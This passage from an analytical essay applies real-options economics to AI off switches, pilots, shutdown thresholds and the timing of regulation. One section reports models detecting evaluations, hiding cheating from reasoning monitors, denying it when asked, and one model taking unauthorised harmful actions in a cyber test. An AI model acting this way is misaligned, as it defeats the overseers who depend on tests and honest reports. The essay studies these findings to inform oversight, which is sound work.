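The wider spread alone raises the switch value by 3.67. If the mean also falls to zero, the switch value rises by another 4.34, because the system and the fallback now have the same expected value. But the overseer's expected value is 11.97, down from 13.96 before the news, so a more valuable switch doesn't mean the overseer is better off.

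If the mean falls to −30, the switch is worth less than it was at the start, despite the extra uncertainty, because the fallback is now clearly the better choice. This assumes that people can still return to the fallback without a switch. If the system is already running and the switch is the only way out, people without it would be stuck with an expected loss of 30, and the switch is worth 32.50.

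### What volatility means for an AI system

A share price moves every day, so an option on it always faces new uncertainty, but the uncertainty about a project may run out. Rasmusen notes that if the value of a project becomes known on a certain date, its riskiness then drops to zero. Uncertainty could also shrink for an unchanging model that handles the same kinds of insurance claims for years. As its owner gradually learns how good the model is, the switch loses value unless something changes.

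Capability may change when a supplier replaces the model with a stronger one, and the owner then has to start learning again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own risk assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change is closer to the 1% drop than to a normal distribution.

The tasks can change too. A company that gives its claims system authority to make payments changes the stakes even if the model stays the same, and earlier test results may be a poor guide to the new work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds that the usual operational data don't fill this gap. Clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system serves its deployer's goals, but not whether it helps users check its answers. A firm can therefore collect a lot of data and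 still resolve only part of the variance that matters.

The last source of volatility is a difference between how a system behaves in tests and in use. This is particularly awkward because tests are the main way to learn about a system before deployment.

### How much do evaluations reveal?

If the overseer knows the size and direction of a test's error, they can subtract it; otherwise, the error works like noise. If a system's value has a standard deviation of 20 and a test measures it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 20, the test resolves half of the variance. If the error's standard deviation is 35, the test resolves about a quarter. If every system behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it, good and bad systems get the same result, so the test resolves none of the variance.

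Recent evidence suggests that this error is a serious problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long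 reasoning to carry out.

A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI staff working with a coding agent to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real tasks make a model just as suspicious as test tasks do, the test may still reasonably represent its behaviour in use. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is worse, because it disappears on deployment and the model's behaviour may change with it.

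There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour, but not of how much. Anthropic had a judge score audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for this awareness, with 6 or more meaning that it was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 43%, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Valuing a switch requires such an estimate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

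Tests may also make models look worse than they are. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. It also found that telling a model it was in real use did not effectively convince it. An overseer who discounts every good result as an act but accepts every bad one at face value could shut down useful systems.

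But bad results do carry information, as an incident in AISI's own testing shows. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. The original test resolved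 some uncertainty, but it also caused harm that overriding or shutting down the model afterwards could not undo.

Asking the system is not a reliable substitute for watching it. AISI tested whether models would cheat by pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Often they hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many cases.

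None of these studies measures the share of variance that an overseer resolves in time, so the effect on a switch's value remains a matter of judgement, but their findings point in a worrying direction. Suppose a new model doubles the standard deviation from 20 to 40, while the share of variance that monitoring resolves falls from 25% to 4%. The standard deviation of the updated estimate then falls from 10 to 8, and the switch loses about half its value, falling from 0.83 to 0.40, even though uncertainty about the system has doubled. If better monitoring brought the share back to 25%, the switch would be worth 3.96, so the improvement would be worth 3.56.

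## How does irreversibility change the choice between deploying, piloting and waiting?

Better monitoring is useful only if the overseer can still act on what it reveals. The overseer can keep that ability by deploying the system with a working off switch, running only a limited pilot, or waiting to deploy. The best choice depends on what people can undo later and whether they can learn about the system without running it.

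### The value of not committing yet

Environmental economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Conventional cost-benefit analysis favors clearing a forest if the expected benefits of clearing it exceed those of preserving it. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in a separate paper that year, also considered leaving the forest standing for now and deciding after learning more. The extra value of that choice is called quasi-option value. Unlike an older "option value" in the same field, which depends on people disliking risk, quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

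OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be turned into farmland. The benefit of the farmland is known, but the value of keeping the forest is not, because it may or may not contain useful genetic information. Someone who waits will find out. If the forest proves valuable, they keep it and get 320, instead of the 140 they would get by clearing it late. If it doesn't, they clear it and get 140, instead of the 60 they would get by keeping it. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, while a promise today to preserve the forest for ever is worth 190, so being able to change the decision later is worth 40.

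Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment, here either clearing the forest now or preserving it permanently. It is zero if waiting would provide no new information. The OECD also warns against adding it to the forest's other benefits, which would count it twice if the analyst has already valued the choice to wait.

Estimates of the size of quasi-option value are scarce and vary a lot. In one study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing without another year of learning was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay.

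### Waiting compared with a switch

The same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose running it now earns 2 more than the fallback. In a later period, the system will be worth either 30 more than the fallback, with probability 0.6, or 35 less, with probability 0.4. The overseer learns which before that period begins.

- Deploying without a switch is worth 2 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 35 = 6.
- Deploying with a perfect switch is worth 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 20.
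- Waiting for the news is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

For someone who can't build a switch, the quasi-option value of waiting is 18 − 6 = 12. A perfect switch is worth 14 if the only alternative is to deploy without one. If the overseer could also have waited for the news, the switch adds only the 2 that the system earns in the meantime.

Waiting is worth less if it may not produce the information the overseer needs. Suppose tests during the delay settle the question with probability *r*. If they teach the overseer nothing, the overseer deploys anyway, for an expected 4. Waiting is then worth 4 + 14*r*, which beats deploying without a switch if *r* is above one seventh. *Information and the concept of option value* establishes the related result that option value, in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's sense, can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. Some of that paper's conclusions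 need modifying when a developer can choose how much to develop as well as whether to develop.

### When does more learning justify more caution?

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) works out when people who expect to learn more should be slower to take steps they can't undo. In the model, someone makes a first choice, receives a signal about the future, and then makes a second choice, which the first may have restricted. Epstein compares two cases with the same initial uncertainty but different signals. One signal is more informative than another if everybody who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the other.

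If the first choice is all or nothing, a full commitment also fixes the later decision, so its value doesn't depend on the signal. A better signal can only raise the value of staying flexible. In the example above, deploying without a switch is worth 6 whatever the overseer finds out, while the value of waiting rises from 4 to 18 as the tests improve. So anyone who was right to wait with poor information would also be right to wait with good information.

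The effect of better information is harder to predict when commitments can be partial. Let *J*(*x*, *p*) be the best expected payoff still available after a first choice *x*, when the later belief is *p*. Epstein's theorem concerns the gain in *J* from increasing *x* slightly. If that gain is convex in *p*, better information raises the best *x*. If it is concave, better information lowers the best *x*. If it is neither, better information can raise or lower the best *x*.

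One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can't turn a highway back into a farm. Here *x* is the farmland left intact. An extra acre is useful later only if the planner turns out to want it, so its value is the larger of zero and an amount that is linear in beliefs. This value is convex in beliefs, so the planner should pave less when better information is on the way. As with a switch, information matters only if it could change the later decision.

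Expecting better information can also be a reason to commit more now. Suppose a person divides wealth between spending, which is irreversible, and saving for an investment with an uncertain return. If they expect to know more about the return before they invest, they save more when their relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much they dislike proportional losses) is below 1. Above 1, they save less, because they expect to invest more wisely later and so need to put less aside. At exactly 1, their saving doesn't change. Similarly, an organisation that expects much better monitoring next year might reasonably take more risk this year.

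Later work suggests that such exceptions are not typical. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, concluded that the link between learning and caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. According to a closely related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the link holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, and fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between periods.

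### Lock-in, sunk harm and permanent shutdown

People may call an AI deployment irreversible for three different reasons, and these have different effects on what a switch is worth.

Lock-in takes away the chance to withdraw. In the two-period example, suppose an organisation that hasn't paid for a way out has a probability *l* of being stuck by the time the news arrives. If it isn't stuck, it can withdraw as easily as if it had paid. Suppose also that a share *h* of the harm lands before any withdrawal takes effect. If the organisation deploys, keeping a way out is then worth

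14 × *l* × (1 − *h*).

If the old claims desk will still be there next year whatever the insurer does, *l* is zero and the insurer has no reason to pay to keep it. If the staff will certainly have left unless the insurer pays to keep them, *l* is 1 and keeping them available is worth up to 14. Lock-in therefore makes a way out more valuable, as long as the organisation pays for it while it is still available.

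Sunk harm, the share *h* in this formula, has the opposite effect. If half the harm occurs before the switch acts, a bad outcome still causes a loss of 17.5. Deploying with the switch is then worth 2 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 17.5 = 13, less than the 18 from waiting for the news. The two options are equal when *h* is one seventh, because the expected sunk harm, 14*h*, then equals the 2 gained by starting early. So even a switch that always works may not justify deploying now if more than about 14% of the harm occurs before anyone uses it.

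A shutdown can also be irreversible, because the supplier may retire the model or the users may move to another service before the overseer wants to restart it. Suppose a warning leaves the overseer thinking the system is equally likely to be worth 30 or −35, which gives an expected value of −2.5. If the overseer can pause the system, find out which value is right and restart it if the value is 30, the average payoff is 15. If every shutdown is permanent, stopping now gives zero. Running the system until the truth emerges, then stopping it if it is bad, gives 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 17.5 = 6.25 if half the harm is done by then. The overseer should therefore keep running the system even though its expected value is below the fallback's, because stopping would give up the chance that it is good. Being able to restart the system makes the shutdown switch more valuable and lets the overseer use it sooner.

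### Which actions can be undone?

The share of sunk harm depends on which actions the system takes. It is much lower for an agent that edits files with saved copies than for one that sends emails to customers. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting an agent's actions into five classes, with a default rule for each.

| Class | What recovery would take | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
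| R0 | Nothing, as the action has no outside effect | The agent acts alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | The agent acts, then reports it |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | The agent asks, or uses an agreed budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | The agent asks every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the action | The agent never acts alone |

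An action counts as R1 only if it leaves a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message doesn't meet the last condition if somebody has already read it.

Their registry covers 536 tools that agents can call. It lists 62% as R0, meaning they have no effects, and 115 of the other 203 as R4. These labels are drafts, and people may disagree about them. One of the two authors, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and matched the registry on only 75. Where the two differed, the author's rating was usually more pessimistic. This isn't an independent check, but it suggests that people can't tell just from a tool's name how reversible its effects are.

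Undoing an agent's action after a delay can do harm that undoing it at once would not. In experiments where an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph, restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A more careful merge kept the colleague's change, but a person had to decide when both edits touched the same line.

Recovery also has a cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes the lowest possible cost of recovery from the worst-case cost. In its example, a shopping agent can reverse adding an item to a cart at a cost of 1. Reversing an order, so that the item is back in the cart, costs 3 if the shop hasn't sent it and 12 if it has. But the item may sell out while the agent is trying to put it back, forcing the agent to search again, and this can happen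 any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking any action without an acceptable limit on its worst-case cost.

This kind of approval complements an off switch because, if the overseer has to approve every R4 action, less of the harm is beyond repair when a shutdown comes. In the two-period example, reducing *h* from one half to one tenth raises the value of deploying with a switch from 13 to 18.6, just above the value of waiting. But approval requests also cause interruptions. A gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested on recorded runs of an agent doing harmless tasks would have required approval about 1.6 times per run.

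### How slowly should a whole economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the logic of waiting to every sector of an economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good in any sector still using it. Only some sectors can then go back to the old technology.

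Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate, so every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be one at all. Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* its arrival rate if so, and *η* the probability that a sector can't switch back. Write *O* and *N* for the quality of the old and new technologies, *g* and *G* for their growth rates, *ρ* for the discount rate, and *δ* for the damage per unit of the new technology's quality. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one when

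*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now. On the right, *μλ* is the current rate at which disaster may strike, and *η* is the chance of being stuck with the new technology if it does. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is all the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and others follow as disaster comes to seem less likely. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

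Optimal adoption is very slow with the illustrative numbers in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They assume a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50% chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back afterwards. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

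A better technology can call for slower adoption, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to a sector that cannot stop using it. And when future gains are very large, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. With the same numbers in the formula, the effect depends on the stage of adoption. The first sector adopts after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one, but the last sector adopts later with the faster one. The result also relies on the assumption that damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. It can reverse in sectors where the technology would still be worth using, as an appendix shows.

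The important term for an off switch is *η*. If *η* were zero, every sector could always switch back, the right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. With 2.6% growth, reducing *η* from one half to one tenth brings full adoption forward from year 43 to about year 22. In this model, a reliable way to switch back therefore both limits the damage from AI and lets people use it earlier. This is partly because the model assumes that a sector that can switch back does so at once and suffers no further harm.

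In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms in less dangerous sectors decide when to adopt and keeps firms in other sectors from adopting until a set date.

### What if only use reveals the harm?

Epstein, like Acemoglu and Lensman, assumes that information arrives regardless of what people do. This is doubtful for AI, since some faults appear only when real customers use a system. If running the system is the only way to get the information, someone who waits learns nothing and faces the same gamble later, with an expected value of 4. This changes the ranking of deploying, piloting and waiting.

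| Choice | News arrives anyway | Only running the system reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 18 | 4 |
| Deploy without a switch | 6 | 6 |
| Deploy with a switch, half the harm sunk | 13 | 13 |
| Deploy with a perfect switch | 20 | 20 |

Deploying with an imperfect switch is now much better than waiting. The switch is also worth more, because waiting can no longer replace it with little loss.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) develops this point in a direct reply to Acemoglu and Lensman. In its two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from not at all to fully. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, so half adoption gives an even chance. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence of harm appears at a fixed rate regardless of adoption.

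The next table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt even without learning, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

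Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 2, and that the second period counts for 90% of the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 50%. With learning through use and reversible adoption, the limit rises to about 66%, because an expected loss now is a price worth paying to find out. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints this threshold with a wrong sign, so the figure here comes from the payoffs in its proof.)

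If adoption can't be reversed and the probability of harm is exactly 50%, the payoffs imply that the planner should begin with half adoption. The gain from learning is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share adopted. The first factor is the chance of discovering harm, and the second is the part of the economy that can still benefit from the discovery. A tiny trial is unlikely to reveal anything, and full adoption would reveal any harm only after the whole economy had adopted.

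This is a problem for small pilots. Suppose a pilot in the earlier example runs at a tenth of full scale, with half of any harm sunk. If it is certain to settle the question, it is worth 0.2 + 18 − 0.7 = 17.5, far more than full deployment with the same switch. But if the overseer learns nothing from it, they must decide whether to deploy based on what they already know. The pilot is better than full deployment only if its chance of settling the question is above about 66%. If that chance fell in proportion to scale, to 10%, the pilot would be worth only 5.5, less than deploying without a switch.

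Whether testing or use is the better way to learn about a harm probably depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials because these behave much the same in use as in the test. Tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test can show whether an AI tutor gives wrong answers, but not how students' motivation will change once every school has one. Testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon is more like testing a drug, and it would be reckless to learn about that danger through use.

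Gans also finds that when adoption is reversible, spending on harm mitigation and speeding up adoption in order to learn are substitutes, so people have less need to learn through use if they can limit the harm by other means. A second Gans paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), considers two competing technologies whose dangers appear only through use. Supporting the less popular one keeps an alternative available in case the more popular one proves harmful. But a regulator may do better to put more resources into the more popular one, until it is good enough to be worth using despite the harm. For an AI deployment, the corresponding choice is between maintaining the fallback and spending the same money on improving the system.

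### A limit on speed

People usually learn in both ways at once. A side effect may become visible only after many people have used a system for several years, so neither a large rollout nor a long wait would reveal it alone. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, but its interests may differ because it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

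The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm is learning or how far the firm's interests differ from its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fairly simple rule still gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then sets that speed as the maximum. The firm may go more slowly. They call the rule an adaptive speed limit because the maximum changes as the regulator learns from both wider use and the passage of time.

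The rule works because the firm is keener to expand than society is, so if it stays below the limit, it probably has a reason that society would share, such as bad news that the regulator hasn't seen. Slowing down on such news leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had set the pace. A firm with no such news can go no faster than the regulator would have gone.

Some policies look good in advance, but the regulator would want to change them once the firm had acted. The second main result is that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best worst-case result and never gives the regulator reason to replace it with a clearly better one. This matters for AI because a government can't easily promise not to revise its rules.

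The paper's model has no off switch, since the technology level can never fall. A speed limit partly substitutes for one by keeping part of the decision open. It also allows time for mitigation. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology may become safe as people develop remedies, but this happens more slowly at larger scales.

### What a company learns from a pilot

In Tewari's model, a pilot teaches a company how to use AI well, whereas the pilots considered so far reveal whether a system is harmful. The company's profit depends on the quality of the available AI and on the company's skill, which includes how well it has prepared its data, redesigned its work and trained its staff. A pilot builds that skill while the company waits to see how far AI progresses. If the company deploys immediately, it earns money from the start, but its system captures only a fraction of later progress.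 Tewari calls this fraction "modularity", and it is high if the company can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it.

A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds raises the discounted expected profit from later deployment by more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot. Even a polished demonstration is worth very little if it teaches the company nothing it could use with the next model.

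The numerical examples show how much modularity matters. They measure AI quality on a scale where today's level is 1.

| Expected future quality | Share of progress captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

With these values, immediate deployment is best at an expected quality of 1.8 if the system captures at least 48% of later progress. At an expected quality of 2.4, it must capture at least 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment, because a company that commits early is left with an outdated system, though the only loss is to its own profit. Faster progress can also justify delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but there the reason is that a more capable technology does more damage to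 those who can't abandon it. The risk of rivals getting ahead weakens the case for delay.

Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the firm's investments. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The model assumes that modularity costs nothing and that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. In practice, a company may learn nothing from a pilot, which would make piloting less attractive, but it may also learn that a project is hopeless before spending much on it.

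### Should governments wait before regulating?

The same mathematics can support delaying regulation instead of AI. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a regulator also has a real option, because it can act now or wait until it knows more. A law written before anyone knows where the problems lie may address the wrong ones. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated in the United States, which already has more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. Rinehart answers concerns about human survival by saying that detection is more important than prevention.

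Companies keep deploying AI while the regulator waits, so waiting uses up one option while preserving another. Government policy on climate change involves the same trade-off. The OECD explains that a government that delays avoids sinking money into emission cuts that may prove unnecessary, but allows irreversible warming in the meantime.

In the two-period example, a government that imposes no rule gets the value of immediate deployment, which is 6 if nobody can withdraw the system later, 13 if they can but half the harm is sunk, and 20 if they can withdraw it before it does any harm. A temporary ban is worth 18 if tests reveal the news meanwhile and 4 if they don't. A permanent ban is worth zero. Rinehart's conclusion is therefore right if the ban would be permanent or would stop people learning, but wrong if the ban would be temporary, tests would be informative, and the deployment would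 be hard to withdraw or would do much of its harm early.

So it matters which commitment is harder to reverse. Technology can be very persistent. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans recalls that the US nuclear industry settled on light-water reactors largely because the navy had chosen them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. Light-water reactors stayed dominant for decades. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. By contrast, the US order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

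Regulation can also become entrenched. Rinehart notes that large companies often want clear federal rules because these reduce their legal risk, and companies that have already paid to comply may have little interest in their repeal. But lawmakers can give a rule an expiry date, or write it as a limit that rises as evidence comes in. Making a technology reversible once millions of people depend on it is much harder. A temporary and narrow rule is therefore probably easier to undo than a widespread deployment, though a permanent licensing system may not be.

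Rinehart's argument also relies on the power to shut a system down. A regulator can reasonably wait if its recall powers would let it remove a dangerous system from use in time. Better detection helps with harms that build up slowly, such as a claims system that underpays some customers, because the regulator can stop the harm and order compensation, but it does little for a harm that is complete by the time anyone detects it.

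## When should the switch be pulled?

An overseer deciding when to shut down a system has to weigh the chance that it will recover against the losses from waiting. Choosing the best time is called an optimal stopping problem, and it has an exact solution if the system's value changes in a simple enough way.

### The abandonment threshold

Let *V* be the value of letting the system run indefinitely, and suppose it follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of a share price. This means *V* changes continuously by random percentages that don't depend on its past, with average growth rate *α* and volatility *σ*. Shutdown is permanent and leaves the overseer with a fallback of fixed value *F*. The overseer discounts the future at rate *r*, and the system generates income of (*r* − *α*)*V* per year while it runs.

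Nothing in this problem depends on the date, so the best plan is to shut down the first time *V* falls to some level *L*. The overseer then gains *F* − *L*. That gain is worth less today, because it lies an unknown distance in the future. On average, the discount factor is (*V*/*L*)ᵝ, where *β* is the negative solution of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *αβ* − *r* = 0.

The plan is therefore worth (*F* − *L*) × (*V*/*L*)ᵝ. A lower *L* makes the gain larger but puts it further off. Setting the derivative with respect to *L* to zero gives *L* = −*β*(*F* − *L*), so the best level is

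*L*\* = *F* × *β*/(*β* − 1).

The table uses zero average growth and a 5% discount rate, which makes the payout rate 5% too. The fallback is worth 100, so it earns 5 a year.

| Volatility | Shut down when *V* falls to | System's yearly income at that point | Value of the switch when *V* is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 3.6 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 54 | 2.7 | 22.5 |
| 40% | 30 | 1.5 | 41.4 |

Higher volatility makes the switch worth more, but it also means the overseer should wait longer to use it, because a system that is doing badly may still recover. With zero growth and 20% volatility, the overseer should pull the switch when the system's earnings fall to 54% of what the fallback would earn. That figure is the reciprocal of the one in McDonald and Siegel's rule for starting a project, which is to invest when benefits reach 186% of costs. At 40% volatility, the overseer should keep running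 a system even when it earns less than a third of what the fallback would earn.

The volatility in the formula has to measure actual changes in the system's value. In a later paper, Rasmusen distinguishes uncertainty about a policy's expected profits from noise in its cash flow. The uncertainty makes the right to abandon the policy valuable, while the noise makes it harder to learn when to abandon it. An overseer who mistakes noisy monthly results for volatility will set the threshold too low and wait too long to pull the switch.

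### Good news and bad news

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) explains the value of this kind of patience as part of a theory of business cycles. An investor can commit to a project now or wait for more information. The investor should commit if the cost of waiting exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. Good news doesn't affect the comparison, because the investor would still want the project after hearing it. So it can be right to start a project with a small positive expected value today and to put off another with a very large one. Bernanke's 1983 version calls this the "bad news principle". Maoz summarises it as saying that, given the current return, willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is.

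For a permanent shutdown, the principle is reversed. Only good news counts, because the overseer would regret shutting down only if good news followed. Suppose a system will earn 2 less than the fallback over the next month, after which the overseer will learn whether it has recovered. There is a 10% chance that it has, which would make it worth 30 more than the fallback. Running it for the month loses 2 but brings an average gain of 3, so the overseer should leave it on. If it hasn't recovered, the overseer would shut it down, so it makes no difference whether its future value relative to the fallback is −40 or −4,000.

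Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi give a more general exit rule in *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle*. A firm should value staying open as if its income at each future date would be the highest level reached between now and then, and close only when that value is no more than it would get by closing. The 54% threshold fits this rule. At that threshold the system earns 2.7 a year, and its expected value under this generous assumption is exactly 100, the same as the fallback's.

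This reasoning suits a disappointing system much better than a dangerous one. In the example, the overseer could shut down the system before any of the loss of 4,000 occurred. A dangerous system may cause that loss during the month of waiting, in which case the size of the loss matters a great deal. Geometric Brownian motion has a similar weakness because *V* never jumps, so the overseer can always stop exactly at the threshold. If a system's value can fall suddenly, it may be far below the threshold before anyone can act.

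Jumps also weaken the formula's case for waiting. Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi show that large gaps between option thresholds and those from a simple comparison of present values result partly from assuming Brownian motion. The gap narrows if jumps replace some of the continuous movement while the variance stays the same. An overseer who expects occasional sudden failures should therefore be wary of a threshold as low as 30%.

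### A system that may be dangerous

A better model for such a system starts from the chance of a disaster. Suppose running it yields 1 a month more than the fallback. With probability *p*, it is of a dangerous kind that has a 2% chance each month of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from one more month is then

*p* × 0.02 × 1,000 = 20*p*.

If we ignore the value of further learning, the overseer should pause the system once 20*p* exceeds 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 5%. At that point the system is still 95% likely to be safe, so an overseer following this rule will usually pause systems that would have done no harm. The size of the loss now matters. If it were 10,000, the limit would be 0.5%.

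Each month without a disaster lowers *p*, but only slowly. If *p* starts at 10%, it takes 37 such months to fall to 5%.

How much this learning matters depends on whether the overseer can restart the system. Suppose stopping is permanent, the overseer can learn only by running the system, and they would stop it after a first disaster. With a discount rate of 5% a year, it is worth running the system until *p* reaches 24%, because stopping would give up decades of income from a system that is probably safe. This treats a disaster as an ordinary loss that the overseer can absorb, so it would be a terrible rule for a disaster that nobody could recover from.

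A cheap pause changes the answer completely.

| What the overseer can do | Stop or pause when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Stop permanently, and learn only by running the system | 24% |
| Pause and restart for free, learning equally fast either way | 5% |
| Pause for a month of tests that settle the question, at an extra cost of 20 | 2.6% |
| Pause for the same tests at no extra cost | 0.13% |

In the last case, the overseer gives up only one month's income and avoids a large expected loss. Even if the tests caught just half of the dangerous systems, the limit would be only about 0.25%. A warning far too weak to justify abandoning a system may therefore easily justify pausing it to investigate.

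### Restarts and delays

Being able to restart also changes the threshold for a system that is merely disappointing. If stopping and restarting are free, the overseer should stop the system as soon as it earns less than the fallback, which raises the threshold in the earlier example from 54 to 100. If each restart costs 5, or one year of the fallback's income, and volatility is 20%, the overseer should stop the system when its value falls to about 76 and restart it when its value passes about 142. Between those levels, the overseer should leave the system as it is, whether running or stopped. Dixit (1989) found the same kind of gap, called hysteresis, in firms' decisions to enter and leave a market, and showed that it is significant even when sunk costs are small. A shutdown that lasts a few weeks, like the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, is closer to this case than to permanent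 abandonment.

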